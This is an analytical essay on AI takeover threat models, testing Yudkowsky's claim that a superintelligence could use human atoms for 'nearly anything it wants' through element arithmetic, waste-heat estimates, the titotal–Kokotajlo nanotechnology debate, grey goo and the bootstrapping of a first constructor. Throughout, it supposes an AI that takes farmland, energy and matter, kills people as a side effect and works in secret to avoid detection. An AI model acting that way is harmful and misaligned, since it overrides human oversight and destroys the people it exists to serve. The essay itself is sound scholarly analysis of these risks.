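In round textbook figures, a 70-kilogram person consists of 43 kilograms of oxygen, 16 of carbon, 7 of hydrogen, 1.8 of nitrogen, 1 of calcium, 0.8 of phosphorus and about half a kilogram of other elements. A machine that uses only chemistry can't change one element into another, so these amounts limit what it could make from a body.

| Product | Element that runs out first | Most that one body could supply |
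|---|---|---|
| Water | Oxygen | 48 kg |
| Polyethylene | Carbon | 19 kg |
| Diamond | Carbon | 16 kg |
| Steel paperclips of 1 gram | Iron | 4 paperclips |
| Silicon for chips | Silicon | About 1 g, under a hundredth of a standard wafer |
| Copper wire | Copper | 0.07 g |

An AI that wanted steel paperclips would get four from each person. If it accepted diamond ones of the same size, it would get about 35,000, because the body contains much more carbon than iron and diamond is less than half as dense as steel.

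Some ways of using people's atoms need hardly any construction ability. A furnace turns a body into carbon dioxide, water vapour and ash, and plants turn carbon dioxide and water into wood. The part of the strong claim that requires much construction ability is "nearly anything it wants".

The amounts are also tiny. About 8.3 billion people with an average mass of 50 kilograms, children included, have a total mass of about $4.2\times10^{11}$ kilograms. The Earth's crust has a mass of about $2.8\times10^{22}$ kilograms, so the ratio is

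$$\frac{4.2\times10^{11}}{2.8\times10^{22}} = 1.5\times10^{-11},$$

or about one part in 70 billion. All the iron in everyone's bodies comes to about 25,000 tonnes, which the world's steelmakers produce in about seven minutes. All the carbon comes to about 95 million tonnes. The air holds more than 9,000 times as much in carbon dioxide, and burning fossil fuels releases that amount in about three and a half days. If the AI wanted bodies as fuel, it would get roughly as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 25 seconds.

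Bostrom's phrase "conveniently located atoms" suggests the reply that concentration matters as well as quantity. A human body is nearly a quarter carbon, while average rock contains well under 1%. But coal is mostly carbon and doesn't move around as people do, and known reserves contain more than a trillion tonnes of it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model supports a better reply. In it, the agent strips a region whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses, however small the region's share of the total. An AI that wanted as much carbon as possible would therefore still collect people's carbon after using up the richer sources, provided that it gained more than it used in collecting it. This defends the sentence about atoms, but only for a late stage, because an AI that had already used the coal, the forests and the air would have killed people long before it had any use for their bodies.

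### What people live on

Defenders of the argument can say that "your atoms" was always shorthand for everything people live on, as Bostrom's remark about local resources suggests. Those resources contain far more matter than human bodies do. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and the ground, roughly 10,000 times the combined mass of their bodies. Farms and pasture cover more than a third of the land.

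An AI could starve people by covering farmland with solar panels. Factories already make these panels, mostly from silicon, aluminium and glass. Silicon and aluminium are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust. In this version of the argument, the AI doesn't need a new kind of constructor.

The AI does need a reason to want that much land. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. Panels covering an area the size of the Sahara would supply more than four times the world's present energy use, and panels covering an area equal to all farms and pasture would supply about 24 times. An AI with moderate needs could leave farmland alone and build in deserts, where it would get more sunlight. The limited claim therefore depends on either the AI's demand growing without a natural stopping point, as Omohundro and Bostrom argue it would,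 or the AI being careless about where it builds.

The side-effect claim depends on growth even more. The Earth absorbs about $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, at the rate of an object with a temperature of 255 kelvin. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If an industry released half as much heat again, the radiating temperature would have to rise to

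$$255 \times 1.5^{1/4} \approx 282 \text{ kelvin}.$$

That is a warming of about 27 degrees, before counting any changes in clouds, ice or water vapour. Much less would be a catastrophe.

Such an industry would release about $6\times10^{16}$ watts, 3,000 times as much as people use now. Solar panels on the ground couldn't produce this much extra heat, since they mostly collect energy that the planet would have absorbed anyway, so the energy would have to come from nuclear reactions or from sunlight collected in space. Starting from its present size, industry would take about 400 years to reach this level if it grew by 2% a year, and under 12 years if it doubled every year.

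The side-effect claim therefore needs a closed industry that doubles quickly. Its products can be as ordinary as power stations and the machines that build them. Computers work better when they are cool, so an AI might prefer to limit the warming or move its industry into space, where there is more sunlight. But that preference doesn't show that the AI would stop before the warming became fatal to people.

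### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

Most public argument about construction has concerned the scenario in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, where tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material kill everyone. In September 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this scenario in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. Yudkowsky had invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" only about two years earlier, so titotal looked at the research behind it, Freitas and Merkle's programme for building with diamond.

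That programme, the Nanofactory Collaboration, proposed a desktop machine that would make many kinds of diamond-like product. Its main input would be simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, perhaps with small amounts of molecules containing oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. It would also need an outside supply of electricity and cooling. The machine could not use soil or seawater directly, so an AI relying on those would need other machines to break them down and deliver the carbon as gas.

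The programme produced calculations but hardly any experiments on diamond. Its one experimental team, Moriarty's, spent ten months on diamond, got a few poor images of the surface, and switched to silicon. According to titotal, nobody can tell whether a tool has placed an atom correctly without reliable images of the surface. He or she thought that factories of this kind were at least many decades away at the current rate of research.

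According to titotal, faster thinking would help only in part. An AI learning Go can play 100,000 games a minute, but a good quantum-chemical simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and laboratory work requires someone to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. AI could already help with tasks such as classifying images and tuning the tip of a microscope.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied in the comments that titotal had answered the wrong question. He accepted that ordinary human science might well take most of a century, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought the failure of Yudkowsky's first, amateur guess at a method was very little evidence against that, since people in the nineteenth century could have predicted aeroplanes without being able to say how to build one.

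Kokotajlo and titotal agreed on a good deal. Kokotajlo gave about an 80% chance that a general-purpose, self-copying diamond factory is possible at all, and 95% if any material will do. titotal gave diamond 10% at most, but put the chance above 95% that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist in some material. Both thought that a galaxy of superintelligences with a million years to spend would almost certainly build whatever is possible. Kokotajlo guessed that there was a 50% chance people will actually see some very powerful nanofactory, and about a 5% chance they will see one made of diamond. He said he had made up the 50%, and suspected that titotal's numbers were made up too.

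These numbers describe different machines. Dropping the diamond requirement makes the machine more likely to exist, but it also removes the reason for expecting it to make so many things. A commenter called Muireall argued that diamond was attractive because it was stiff enough to put each molecule in a definite place. Without it, the designer is likely to end up with something closer to biology, where parts drift about, each step works only some of the time, and other machinery has to do repairs and recycling. titotal conceded only that something better than bacteria is possible, and said there was no way to know how much better.

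That November, Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid", because it made people panic over the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices, and now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds. Yudkowsky's point holds despite the bad label. Flesh tears where weak forces join its parts, however strong the bonds inside its molecules are. Evolution can reach a stronger design only through small changes that are each useful on their own, whereas an engineer can change several parts at once.

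This is a good reason to think that machines could beat cells at something. But strength is separate from the range of things a machine can make. A diamond shell would make a cell harder to damage, but it wouldn't necessarily let the cell make anything new.

So one can reply that the scenario merely illustrates what a superior intelligence might find, or that nanotechnology is "just one example", but both replies support only the claim that an AI could kill people, not the strong claim.

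### Grey goo

Grey goo means tiny machines that outcompete living things and use up the Earth's resources by copying themselves. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked five experts about it for the 2015 review. Drexler said it couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines for the purpose. He and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, both held that runaway replicators are physically possible in principle, and Phoenix thought someone would likely try to make them eventually. But Drexler and Phoenix expected other dangers, such as cheap mass-produced weapons, to come sooner. Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone thought grey goo was a distant and perhaps unlikely possibility.

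Other sceptics have concluded from the chemistry that anyone designing a free-living replicator would end up with flexible catalysts in water, as in a cell. A replicator made mostly of metal would run short of it, as algae in much of the ocean run short of iron. Small metal parts would corrode quickly. Tools that place carbon atoms on diamond need a vacuum, and a microscopic machine that keeps taking in food and releasing waste could hardly maintain one. Catalysts have to bend to grip and release molecules, so nobody could hold one rigidly in position at room temperature.

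The sceptics' case is strong against the designs it considers, but it rules out grey goo in general only if it applies to every design. Critics replied that an engineer might avoid several of the difficulties at once by changing several things together. They also pointed out that life is a self-copying machine that has already spread across the planet. Most of the sceptics' argument is about machines that work on different principles from cells, and it does not deal with redesigned living things, which might also do enormous damage.

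It matters little for the strong claim who is right. Grey goo makes only more grey goo. It would use people's atoms, as Yudkowsky's sentence says, but only to copy itself, as Langton's loop uses empty cells. The sort of AI that Yudkowsky describes would want the matter for something else, and would need machines that accept new instructions.

### The first general machine

Even if a machine of the right kind is possible, somebody still has to build the first one, which makes the whole job what Deutsch calls a pharaonic task. He notes that such a task can be possible in one place and impossible in another, because it depends on what is already there.

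Let $R_0$ be everything that existing machines and people can make. An AI can supply any instructions it likes, but the first new machine, $M_1$, has to be in $R_0$. Once it exists, it adds its own repertoire, $R(M_1)$, and the next machine has to come from the enlarged set:

$$M_1 \in R_0, \qquad M_2 \in R_0 \cup R(M_1), \qquad M_3 \in R_0 \cup R(M_1)\cup R(M_2), \;\ldots$$

Knowledge lets the AI choose the shortest chain and avoid many dead ends, but the AI still has to complete every step that chain needs. In 1800, the same AI with the same knowledge would have had to start with blast furnaces and hand tools. Today it would start with chip factories and laboratories that make DNA to order, which is why Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario could begin with an email.

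The links also have to work, and nobody can be sure of that by calculation alone. Exact quantum calculations are out of reach for anything large, so chemists use approximations and check them against experiments. To a mind a million times faster than ours, an experiment that takes a day would seem to last about 2,700 years. In the week that Yudkowsky imagined, the AI could run only seven such experiments in a row, although it could run thousands side by side.

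Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a project is thinking and the rest is waiting for the physical world. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $s$ equal to a million, the speedup is about 10, so a project that would have taken people 30 years takes three. This estimate may be too low, because the AI could also shorten the waiting. It might choose better experiments, get more out of each and run them in parallel. Human researchers also do many experiments that turn out to be unnecessary, though nobody knows how many.

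titotal thinks that an AI would face a dilemma. If it uses people in laboratories, it works at their pace. If it wants to do without them, it has to build an automated laboratory, which also takes people, and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that people would serve as hands and needn't set the pace, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation behind them could have such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal asked whether nobody in that obedient nation would tip off the rest of the world.

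The experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted in 2015 thought a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They had human researchers in mind, and an AI might leave fewer traces. But because of the starting problem, the AI would still depend on people for a period. Kokotajlo and titotal disagree mainly about how long that period would last, and neither has evidence that could settle it.

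### Intelligence and wealth

A superintelligence would need physical equipment as well as knowledge to do almost anything with matter, but discussions of superintelligence often infer that ability from its being far cleverer than we are. Deutsch defines wealth as the transformations an entity could perform without creating new knowledge. In his view, wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge, but the capacity of relatively fixed installations for harnessing natural resources has limited it. For example, an engineer who knew every step in making a computer chip could not make one alone on an island.

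Deutsch says that wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge once universal constructors exist. Everyone who had one would have the same equipment, since it could build any other machine, and they would differ only in what they knew how to ask for. Greater intelligence would then mean greater power over matter almost automatically, because intelligence creates knowledge. Anyone who makes the same inference about the present world is tacitly assuming a universal constructor or something close to it. When Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence "just moves atoms around", he is describing what happens after the AI has such a machine.

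Yudkowsky gives a route to a general constructor, from mail-order DNA to better and better molecular machines, rather than simply assuming one. Deutsch's theory also doesn't support the view that intelligence would hit a fixed limit. He classes a shortage of wealth as a parochial obstacle, one that the right knowledge can eventually overcome. The lack of a general constructor is therefore a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't permanently limit what an AI could do.

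### Claim by claim

The strong claim has the least support. The best argument for it is that people, starting from almost nothing, have already learned to make an enormous range of things with their hands, so an AI with similar hands and better ideas should be able to make many more. But no known machine can use arbitrary matter as raw material, and even the proposed nanofactory runs on bottled gas. A human body also contains the wrong elements for many purposes. A large industry could get around this by sorting matter and sending each element where it is useful, but then the claim is about the industry as a whole, and bodies are an insignificant part of its supply. That version may well be true of a very advanced AI eventually, but it doesn't explain how people would die, because they would already be dead by then.

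The limited claim requires much less construction ability. Existing factories can make machines that would use up land, power and water if someone built enough of them. Doubts about whether an AI would want so much, or be allowed to take it, are therefore stronger objections than doubts about nanotechnology. On the construction side, the claim's weak point is that the AI would have to become independent of people. As long as it needs them to run mines and chip factories, it has a reason to keep them fed, and it can do without them only when it has a closed industry of its own. That would take many capable robots, which is a hard engineering problem but requires no new physics or chemistry.

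The side-effect claim needs the same closed industry, which must also double many times. Nothing in the chemistry rules this out, and the industry's products can be ordinary. The claim is weakest on motive, because an AI that could build on that scale could also build elsewhere, so its proponents have to explain why the AI would stay on Earth long enough to overheat it. Their best answer is that the AI would start on Earth, where the factories are, and would have no reason to spend time moving for our sake.
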